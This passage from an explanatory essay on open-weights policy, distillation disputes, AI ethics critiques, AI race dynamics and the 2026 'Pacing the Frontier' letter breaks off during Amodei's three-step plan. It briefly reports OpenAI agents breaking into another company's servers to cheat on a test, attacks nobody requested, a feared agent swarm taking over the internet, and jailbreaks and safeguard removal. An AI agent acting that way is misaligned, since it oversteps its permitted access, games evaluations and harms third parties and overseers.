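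| Funding start-ups | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | General Catalyst | Cheaper products to launch |
| Non-profit software and research | Mozilla, The Linux Foundation | EleutherAI | Models to study and improve |

Economists call chips and cloud computing complements of AI models because people use them together. When one complement becomes cheaper, demand for the other tends to rise. Suppose a hospital has $100,000 a year for AI, and using a closed model would mean spending $60,000 on the model and $40,000 on computing. If the model is free, the hospital can spend up to the full $100,000 on computing. Amazon or Microsoft can rent it the servers, and Nvidia can sell those companies the chips.

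Nvidia has a further reason to favour open weights. Artzi suggests that it gains when many small companies train and run models, because none of them is strong enough to develop its own chips as Google has. Competition among Nvidia's customers could therefore protect Nvidia's own dominance.

Some of the cloud companies gain either way. Amazon and Google signed the letter although both had invested in Anthropic, which refused to sign. OpenAI's business interests make its signature harder to explain. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as jointly warning Washington about powerful open weights. But OpenAI had also published an open model, and the letter committed it to nothing, as no signer promised to release a model.

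None of this makes the argument about competition wrong, since a start-up that downloads a free model saves the same money whatever Nvidia's motives are. But the signers' interests do seem to have affected what they left out. In 2024 Tan asked for open models, interoperability and a curb on self-preferencing. In 2026 Y Combinator, along with Microsoft and Meta, signed a text that asks for open models and public help with computing. The text does not mention equal treatment by cloud companies, the price of chips or who owns which layers of the AI stack. The large signers opposed concentration in models, where free copies would increase demand for what most of them sell, but said nothing about concentration in their own markets.

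### Amodei's reply and the advocates' answer

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered in a company post on 27 July, after critics had begun accusing Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signers that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses.

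His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States has. Such a government could do this in secret, so whether it published the weights was irrelevant. He also feared that criminals would use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Open models may be riskier in this respect, he wrote, because developers can't easily restrict or monitor their use and can never withdraw them. But forbidding American businesses to use them would not stop criminals. He instead supported keeping advanced chips from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

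Amodei disagreed most sharply with the claim about defenders. He thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers, and gave biology as an example. A capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences take years to produce and distribute. In their letter, the signers had discussed only cybersecurity, where a defender with a good model can find and repair a flaw in hours.

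The evidence from the following months was mixed, even in cybersecurity. The House committees report that by September a newer Zhipu model could build complete cyber exploits by itself at about the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Users could remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Ramaswamy and Perault would ask how much danger openness adds to what closed models already allow. That was a strong reply in 2024, when NTIA found too little evidence for restrictions, but it becomes weaker if closed models refuse dangerous requests and equally capable open models can't be made to refuse them.

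The advocates replied that Amodei could restrict open models without banning them. Bokhari (2026), in *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep*, argued that mandatory testing and a crackdown on distillation could significantly limit the development of open models. David Sacks, the investor and former White House adviser who elsewhere accused the leading laboratories of forming a cartel, wrote that Anthropic "won't stop until they kneecap open source". The Next Web added that in June Anthropic had defended its own models by saying that others offered the same capability, which is similar to how advocates defend open models. It also gave Anthropic's best reply, which is that selling access to a model the developer still controls is different from permanently releasing the weights.

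Whether testing would amount to a ban depends on what counts as passing. Suppose an open and a closed model can both explain how to make a pathogen. The closed model might pass because its developer blocks such requests. An examiner who assumed that users would remove the open model's safeguards would have to fail it, along with every other open model of that ability. Amodei wanted tests to establish whether developers could reduce the risk, and pointed to new training methods that might help. He also liked proposals to exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. Such an exemption would spare small developers the cost of testing but would not cover an open model that reached the frontier.

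The government soon chose a policy closer to the advocates' position. On 4 August, eleven days after the letter, top technology companies met at the White House to discuss a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models. The system would exempt open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

### The distillation dispute

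To distil a strong model, a developer sends it many questions, often millions, and trains another model on the answers. Everyone in the dispute accepts that the method has legitimate uses. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Senate in April 2026 that large companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones, as Google does with Gemini Flash, and that academics use the method in research (Toner (2026)).

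The dispute is over developers who distil a competitor's model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and some 150,000, or about 1 per cent, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies and said that Beijing was probably aware of the campaigns, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Moonshot had denied the accusation about Kimi K3, TechRadar reported.

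The July signers defended distillation as part of "a long tradition of learning from, building upon, and improving existing technologies", but they condemned "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" and asked for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to deal with them. Amodei used the same words to endorse that request. The two sides agreed about fraudulent accounts but left open what else the law should forbid. Meta, one of the signers, had forbidden distilling Llama 2 into rival models.

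Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called covert, large-scale distillation a form of intellectual property theft and threatened sanctions. But American copyright protects human authorship, so a company may not own what its chatbot writes, although it can still sue customers who break its terms of service. Critics also thought Anthropic was in an awkward position to accuse others, since it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) noted. Advocates feared that a broad rule would also catch developers who hadn't copied anyone. Text written by chatbots is now all over the internet, so a developer who trains on web pages may find it hard to prove that none of it came from a competitor.

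Part of the case for government action, as a writer in Just Security argued, is that laboratories which extract a model's abilities without paying for computing, engineering and safety work undermine the companies that do. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight company on its trade blacklist over distillation. Anthropic had added its own technical barriers by then. A week later, members of both parties proposed a bill under which federal officials would write guidance on distillation attacks, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

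The strength of the advocates' claim about concentration also depends on who is right in this dispute. The House committees concluded in November that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on abilities taken from American ones, and that the United States had no competitive open alternative at the price customers wanted. If the committees are right, the best free models depend on a few closed companies continuing to pay for the original research, and better defences against distillation would leave open models further behind. If Moonshot's denial is true, open developers can come close to the frontier by themselves, and the advocates have a much stronger case that publishing weights can weaken those companies' control of AI.

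## The AI ethics critics' case: neither "open" nor "safe" AI limits corporate power

If open developers can reach the frontier by themselves, as Moonshot's denial implies, the leading companies will lose some of their hold on AI. AI ethics critics expect the loss to be small, because the companies' power rests on much more than their models. The critics also distrust safety rules that the companies help to write. In their view, large firms use both "open" and "safe" to get the regulation they want.

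### What an open model leaves closed

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the fullest case about openness in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, which *Nature* published in November 2024. Whittaker, a former Google employee, co-founded the AI Now Institute and later became president of Signal, the encrypted messaging service. An earlier version of the paper, which the three circulated in 2023, started from the premise that AI depends on "specialized and costly resources currently pooled in the hands of a few" companies (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023).

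Their paper separates three things that an open release can offer. Transparency means outsiders can inspect the system, including how its developer built it. Reusability means they can put it into their own products. Extensibility means they can build on it, for example by training it further on medical records. A release can offer some of these without the others. Meta let people reuse and extend its Llama models, within the limits of a licence, but did not publish the training data, so researchers could not search it for the questions on a test. EleutherAI published the data and code for its Pythia models as well as the weights, so researchers could study how the models changed during training.

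In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, tried to settle what "open" should mean for AI. As Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) explain, its definition requires developers to release the code, the parameters and information about the data, and to let others use, study, modify and share the system. Most open-weights models don't meet this definition.

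Widder, Whittaker and West then point out that a developer who downloads even the most open model would still lack computing power, data and labour. Much of the computing power comes from Nvidia chips, which work best with Nvidia's own software, CUDA. Anyone can download large collections of web pages, but a company with a popular product also learns from its customers, and a rich one can pay publishers for their archives. Models also need a great deal of labour from people who label examples, rate answers and screen out violent material, often for low pay, and publishing the weights does not help these workers.

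The paper also describes how large firms profit from what they give away. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, the free toolkits most developers have used to build AI. Programmers around the world learned to work the way these two companies did, so Meta could hire people who already knew its tools and adopt outsiders' improvements with little extra work. Publishing a model can bring similar benefits. It can also reduce a firm's paperwork, because the European Union's AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some of it unless they pose a "systemic risk".

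The title claims more than the paper shows. A model that anyone can inspect, reuse and extend is open in the paper's own three senses, and Meta's gain does not make a start-up that uses PyTorch for free any worse off. The paper itself concludes that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power, and that governments should combine it with antitrust enforcement and privacy law. This is hard to dispute for chips, data and labour. Lina Khan, who told founders that openness was only one way to help them, would probably have agreed with that conclusion.

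### Catastrophe and the "good guys"

The critics argue that warnings of future catastrophe draw attention away from the harm AI does now and make AI companies look like the only ones expert enough to write the rules.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru co-wrote a 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots" because they string likely words together without understanding them. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over it. In *Scientific American* in 2023, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued that talk of the end of humanity was hype that hid real harms. Their 2025 book, *The AI Con*, treats promises of utopia and threats of doom as two versions of one sales pitch, since both make the product sound immensely powerful.

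In an interview with Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru said she hears a "coded message" in the warnings that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys, the vanguards of humanity" control it, and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 whether climate change was the real existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every human being, but AI could. Gebru connected the latest warnings to defence contracts and to the approaching sale of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. But she also said the companies were now using the danger as an excuse not to sell shares, which weakens her explanation because it would fit either decision.

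On 1 October 2026, according to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that the heads of the leading companies were lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody could hold them "liable through existing laws". She called this regulatory capture. Three days later Khan, an antitrust progressive, made nearly the same argument on television when she dismissed the White House accord. Both argued that the companies should answer to laws already in force.

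Whittaker objects on moral grounds. In an interview quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she lists people whom AI already endangers, including low-wage workers, Black people, disabled people and those in countries close to climate catastrophe. She argues that waiting for a threat that also reaches "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that the others do not matter until then.

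The philosopher Huw Price argues that unlikely dangers deserve attention in *Big bang, low bar*, written after a *Nature* editorial told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". His rule is that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a good answer to the editorial. It doesn't really answer Whittaker, because it justifies investigating an unlikely disaster, but not doing so before helping people a faulty program has already hurt.

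Events in 2026 made the marketing explanation harder to sustain. *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in the second week of September, Anthropic said Iran had used its model to target US Navy warships, and the press learned of a second cyberattack by OpenAI's agents, which took place before the one on Hugging Face. These were present harms of a kind that safety campaigners had predicted. An agent that breaks into another company's servers to cheat on a test is, as Gebru could reply, just the sort of "faulty, unreliable" system she has in mind, but it is also a capable one.

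The left divided over this. On 14 September, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, wrote in The Intercept that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and "AI war machines". The same day, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of The Nation to be afraid and to "regulate aggressively". *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, in Current Affairs, combines the two positions by asking why private companies should have the power to take such risks. That question points to a weakness in how the critics connect their claims. They do not need to show that the danger is hype, because a real danger would strengthen the case against letting the companies write the rules.

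### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out other fears?

The distraction claim can be tested, at least on the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read five about present problems such as bias, or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Depending on the study, participants then rated how far AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

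The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim were right, the headlines should also have lowered ratings of present harms. The table shows those ratings.

| What people rated about present harms | Study | Scale | Change after catastrophe headlines | Adjusted p-value |
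|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capacity to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capacity to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occurred | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occurred | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

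The p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing many hypotheses, and a few will usually look significant by luck. Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one has strong statistical support. The seventh is a drop of 0.42 in the second study, with a p-value just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The third study, which was larger, did not reproduce that drop. Participants also thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause present harms than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

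Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and takes the risk of extinction seriously, went too far when he concluded in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The participants read a few headlines once, but the critics are complaining about years of coverage. Participants could also give every danger a high score, whereas an editor with one front page or a committee with one afternoon for a hearing has to choose. And the control group read nothing about AI, so the comparison does not show what happens when a story about extinction replaces one about biased software.

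Still, the result counts against the popular version of the claim, in which frightened people forget everything else. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, worked on the opposite problem, that warnings of extinction have not mobilised people for long. CFG's *From catastrophic to concrete* suggests that people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. They become more concerned when the subject is closer to them, such as their jobs.

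The critics care more about legislators, and the evidence that fears of extinction distracted them is mixed. AI Now Institute argues that in 2023 these fears often drew attention away from making policy and enforcing existing law. Its best example is Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. In a speech in London at the time, Vice President Kamala Harris reminded people of threats that were "currently causing harm" and that to many "also feel existential". But President Biden's executive order of the same week, which AI Now itself calls a bright spot, dealt with both kinds of threat. It required reports on the largest models and told agencies to act against discrimination by algorithms.

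California is a second case. In September 2024 the governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risk from AI. By his office's count, he signed 17 other bills on generative AI within about a month, several of them about deepfakes. If concern about catastrophic risk had crowded out concern about present harms, SB 1047 should have been the bill that passed.

### How regulation became the enemy of innovation

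AI Now's 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, better explains why Washington passed so few laws of either kind. It describes how companies that had asked for regulation in 2023 later called it a barrier to innovation. Sam Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that regulation was essential. Fifteen months later, OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047, which AI Now describes as a narrow bill imposing "baseline documentation and review requirements" on the largest companies. Eight Democratic members of Congress also wrote to the governor, worried about California's "innovation economy".

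AI Now is equally critical of Anthropic, which first opposed the bill and then told the governor that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. The criticism is a little unfair, because legislators had amended the bill in between, partly to meet Anthropic's objections, and the company said the changes had improved it.

According to AI Now, the fight over SB 1047 "opened the floodgates" for pitting regulation against innovation. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revoke policies that acted as barriers to American AI. His administration then told European audiences that regulating AI was an economic attack on American companies, and in February the European Commission withdrew a planned directive on liability for harm done by AI. Government still supported the industry, and AI Now points out that subsidies and faster permits for power plants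 came to seem its proper role. Even the National AI Research Resource, a public scheme meant to counter the companies' hold on computing power, became a project of national competitiveness under Biden.

This account puts AI Now at odds with many open-weights advocates. Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and Meta all opposed SB 1047. TechFreedom's Andy Jung told the FTC that the bill would create an agency to license open models, while AI Now saw the bill as imposing a modest duty to keep records. Joy Buolamwini and Yann LeCun both signed a statement about openness in 2023, but by 2025 AI Now was blaming much of the technology industry for wrecking even mild safety legislation.

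OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 also makes one kind of capture less plausible here, since a company that expected the bill to shut out its rivals would have had a reason to support it. AI Now's evidence better fits the other kind, in which companies welcome rules as long as they are voluntary or weak. AI Now observes that most safety work has been voluntary and led by industry, and that the American and British safety institutes developed their testing with companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers. But cooperation does not prove capture. The American institute's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to new models before release, which any inspector would need.

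### Kak's warning about checkbox certification

Amba Kak of AI Now turned this suspicion into a practical warning on 11 September 2026, during a panel at Johns Hopkins University's Washington campus. Hendrix (2026), who moderated the panel, published the discussion in *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. He summarised her point in his newsletter as a warning that the crisis should not lead to checkbox certification in place of real oversight.

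Kak, one of three civil-society representatives at the table at the 2023 summit, praised the commitment there to test models before release. But she warned of "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors", according to AI Now Institute's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*.

A safety certificate can do harm by helping a company defend itself in court against people its model has injured. California's SB 813 would have given developers such a defence if they met the standards of private certifiers approved by the state's attorney general. AI Now objected to this legal shield in 2025, although it wrongly described the bill as letting companies certify their own models.

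A test case for Kak's warning came the next day, when Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators continuous access to the company, much like that of employees. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body to test advanced models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The authority can fine brokers or expel them from the business, and a federal agency has to approve its rules. An AI body without such powers, or without a public agency overseeing it, would be closer to what Kak fears.

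In the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (18 September 2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out what independence would require. They want evaluators to control what they publish and to disclose conflicts of interest. They say no AI company should own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on what it finds. They also want each company to admit several evaluators and let them disagree in public.

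These conditions would prevent the crudest box-ticking, but an evaluator could meet all of them while charging an ordinary fee and having no power to stop a release. CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes evaluators as people who audit AI systems "on behalf of the companies that create them". Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (22 October 2026) asks whether Anthropic's arrangement would create meaningful oversight.

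David Sacks shared some of this distrust. He wrote that METR, a non-profit evaluator, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff" and told the companies to stop pretending it was independent. But he thought product liability and customers' demand for reliable products already gave the companies enough reason to be careful. He objected to an approval process, while Kak wants oversight that is harder to satisfy.

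### Two letters and two tiers

The writer Tim Scott (not the senator) combines the critics' doubts about openness and safety in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, an essay published by the left-wing site Truthout on 1 September 2026. He compares two industry letters from July, the open-weights letter and "Pacing the Frontier". In the second, more than 1,300 people, many of them employees of the leading laboratories, asked the US government to support an international effort to slow frontier development.

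Scott thinks the two letters, which look like opposites, concern different levels of one industry and would lead to a "two-tier arrangement". On the lower tier, downloadable models would spread through offices, schools and police departments. On the upper tier, a few companies would keep the most powerful models and the data centres, and help officials decide what counts as dangerous. Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the open-weights letter, while some of their employees signed the other. Scott does not allege a conspiracy, but he points out that one corporation can profit from both by selling computing power to everyone and keeping its best models to itself.

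Scott agrees with Widder, Whittaker and West that a free model doesn't change who controls the infrastructure. But he takes the dangers of published models, such as the removal of their safeguards, more seriously than most signers of the open-weights letter. He also accepts that "coordinated restraint may indeed be necessary". His objections to the slowdown letter concern who would decide when to slow down and whether costly tests would exclude universities and small developers.

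He also objects to what both letters omit. Neither calls for better conditions for the people who label data. The slowdown letter does not mention harms such as wrongful arrest. Black people account for at least eight of the ten known wrongful arrests that followed a faulty facial-recognition match, according to a Brennan Center report that Scott cites. Buolamwini and Gebru had warned about this kind of error in 2018.

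The voluntary review system that the White House discussed in August fits Scott's prediction. It would exempt open models, which would leave the lower tier largely free, and give the frontier companies a special relationship with the government. But if a real slowdown held the leading laboratories back for a year while everyone else kept working, the downloadable models could catch up, and the companies on the upper tier would have less to sell. The two-tier arrangement he predicts is most likely to last if the limits bind followers as tightly as leaders, or if they are so weak that the leaders never have to stop.

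## The case for strict limits even if few developers can meet them

Many supporters of strict limits would tolerate Scott's two tiers if the alternative were an uncontrolled race to build the most powerful AI. They argue that companies under pressure skimp on safety even when all would gain from restraint, and that nobody can recall published weights. They also argue that rules with a size threshold spare small firms, and that inspectors can watch a few sites more easily than hundreds. Some of these supporters run leading laboratories and could profit from the limits, while others want to stop those laboratories.

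### Why companies race when restraint would pay

Suppose two companies, A and B, compete for a market worth $12 billion in profit. Each can test its next model carefully or rush it out. If both make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one rushes, it takes $10 billion and leaves $2 billion for the other. Each company that rushes also raises the chance of an accident that would hurt both, which lowers each company's expected profit by $2 billion. The table shows their expected profits in billions of dollars, with A's first.

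| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A rushes | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

If developer B is careful, developer A earns 8 by rushing and 6 by taking care. If B rushes, A earns 2 by rushing and nothing by taking care. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both rush and earn 2 each, when they would have earned 6 each if both had taken care. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the leading laboratories. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), when one company announces a breakthrough, the others rush out their own releases, often cutting short planned safety tests.

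Each company gains $2 billion by rushing, whatever the other does, so a fine of more than $2 billion would make both careful if offenders were sure to be caught. If inspectors caught only half of them, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion.

Competition policy can change it too. If customers could switch suppliers easily, so that the first company to arrive took $7 billion instead of $10 billion, neither company would gain by rushing. The interoperability rules that Narechania and Sitaraman want might therefore make AI safer as well as less concentrated.

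In one more elaborate version of the game, which *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces from earlier work by Domingos and Han, the race lasts at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth onward has a 20 per cent chance of being the last. A safe move takes a company forward by 1 and costs it money. An unsafe move takes it forward by 1.5 but raises its risk of a later setback. The leader at the end wins a prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people facing a similar choice responded to their opponent's last move, and that those who were behind chose the unsafe move more often. If companies behave similarly, adding competitors could make the race more dangerous, because most competitors in a race are behind.

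Some theory supports that conclusion, which conflicts with the antitrust progressives' case. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that dividing an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts the industry towards speed. But this result comes from a model, and the experiment was a game, so neither shows how much more carefully a real company would behave with fewer rivals. A monopolist would have nobody to race, but fewer of its customers could leave after an accident.

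A more basic objection is that the companies could stop voluntarily. According to Hendrix, David Sacks told them in September 2026 that he would support a decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough, but that they should stop pretending to need anyone's permission. A writer at AI Impacts, a research group, asks what prevents Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei from agreeing among themselves to pause.

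In the invented example, if each company's haste cost both of them more than $4 billion, instead of $2 billion, taking care would be the better choice even for a company acting alone. So an executive who sincerely expects a catastrophe should apparently not need a rival's promise before taking care. One reply to this objection is that each company thinks its rivals are more reckless than it is, and fears leaving frontier AI to them. Another is that a company can't lose more than it is worth, while everyone else could lose far more in a disaster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a 2026 analysis of two profit-seeking firms, points out that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also counted society's losses.

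*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also shows why timing could matter. In its model, the firms face a risk of disaster once the more advanced one passes a safety threshold. Two equally advanced firms will both pause if they are only slightly past the threshold, but both will race if they are far past it. An industry that waits for overwhelming evidence of danger might therefore find voluntary restraint harder to sustain.

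Companies sometimes hold back on their own. Altman said that the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. These pauses count against the simplest version of the race argument, in which competition never lets a company wait. However, a company that stops selling new models can still stay in the race by using them internally to build better ones.

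### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A company that rushes out a closed model can switch it off, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026, but nobody can switch off a model once its weights are published. A developer that keeps a model closed can still publish it later. Supporters of limits think doubts about a model should therefore count against publishing its weights.

Suppose testers have found nothing wrong with a model, but there is a 5 per cent chance that they missed an ability that would do $40 billion of damage if anyone could download it. Publishing the model now would bring $1 billion in benefits this year. The expected damage is $2 billion, so the developer should offer the model through an API for a year, see how people misuse it, and then publish it if it looks safe. If the chance is only 1 per cent, the expected damage is $400 million, and the developer should publish now.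 The argument for waiting holds only if there is a real chance of severe harm and a year of closed use would probably reveal it, so it does not justify keeping every model closed.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* answered the July letter on open weights with much the same arguments as Amodei. The centre, a San Francisco non-profit, also pointed out that developers of closed models can block newly discovered "jailbreaks", tricks for getting round safeguards.

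Open-weights advocates can answer that criminals may steal a closed model's weights, leaving them with a copy and defenders without one. They can also argue that concentration is hard to undo, because during a year's delay a closed company can sign up customers, collect their data and make it expensive for them to leave. A law may also outlast its purpose. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) warns that regulatory systems tend to be hard to change once governments commit to them. Still, a legislature can repeal a bad law and a court can break up a company, however slowly, whereas no institution can retrieve released weights from everyone who has copied them.

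### Rules for the largest developers only

Supporters of limits answer the complaint about small firms by proposing to exempt them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, puts its main duties on developers that train with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a training run of that size would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. Few start-ups would reach that threshold unintentionally, so most would avoid the law's compliance costs.

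But an exemption of this kind helps a firm only while it stays small. Antitrust progressives care most about the challenger that hopes to overtake OpenAI or Google, and that challenger would have to meet the full requirements just as it became a serious competitor. Supporters of strict limits reply that its models would by then be as dangerous as the leaders' models, and that being new to the market is a poor reason to exempt a firm from a rule meant to prevent catastrophe.

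The amount of computing used in training is also an imperfect guide to a model's danger. A small developer can obtain some of a stronger model's abilities by distilling it, without repeating the original training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concedes that a limit based on a model's capabilities would be preferable. But regulators can count operations before training ends, while nobody knows a model's abilities until it exists. A capability threshold would also apply to small developers of dangerous models, so its supporters can't promise that small firms will always be exempt.

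### Fewer sites to inspect

Countries find it easier to agree on limits when they can count what they are limiting. In presenting its draft treaty, MIRI gives the example of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which listed by name the ships its members had to scrap. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, where cheating was harder to detect.

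Frontier training currently needs large data centres full of chips from very few suppliers. This concentration of supply worries Narechania and Sitaraman, but it would help inspectors trace chips from the factory to the data centres that use them.

Developers are also more likely to all obey a limit when there are fewer of them. If each independently has a 95 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that all obey is about 81 per cent with four developers and 13 per cent with forty. Firms also have more trouble sustaining a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities, according to a finding reported in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Altman gave the Senate a simpler version of the argument about numbers in 2023, saying that a smaller number of companies would be easier to watch.

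Critics can reply that a government able to watch four companies can also pressure them, and that rivals have a reason to expose one another's lapses. Keeping the number of sites small enough to inspect also doesn't require as few developers as some supporters suppose. Twenty developers could rent computing power in the same four inspected data centres, provided the owners had to serve them on equal terms. This would be harder to supervise than four companies, because inspectors would have to know what each tenant was doing, but it would keep much of the benefit of having few sites without giving four companies control of all frontier development.

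### The staff letter of July 2026

Employees of the leading laboratories organised "Pacing the Frontier" with help from two AI-policy non-profits and published it on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026) reported the first count, more than 1,200 signatories across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and Willison (2026) later reported 1,324.

The signers wrote that companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They argued that society might need the option to slow down, but that competition discouraged any company or country from doing so alone. They asked the US government to support work with other countries on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

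The letter's signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, who reprinted the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this mattered because people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or when to act. Winter and Bullock likewise want governments to prepare without imposing burdensome rules, and they oppose a treaty or licensing for now. They support almost unlimited spending on experts, secure testing and better information, so that officials could act competently if the need became clear.

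OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. An early count that Mowshowitz quotes found 546 signers at Anthropic, or 9.8 per cent of its staff, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and DeepMind. The percentages are approximate because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. The endorsements and signatures show that the letter had senior support at several companies, but not that most employees agreed with it.

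Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thought the signers had understated the danger by writing "may need" about a technology that some experts think is likely to destroy civilisation. Scott, writing in Truthout, made the AI ethics critics' objection that the companies could become indispensable to writing the rules. The wording supports both complaints, because it leaves open what would trigger a slowdown and who would decide. The signers could reply that a government has to develop ways of checking compliance before it can sensibly settle either question.

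### Amodei's three steps

Amodei offered a more definite plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He recalled asking what anyone would do with the extra time when people proposed a pause in 2023, since models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thought another year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger.

Two developments had changed his mind. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

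- Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives outside evaluators the access that Anthropic was promising, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. Amodei asked governments to require this of Anthropic's competitors.
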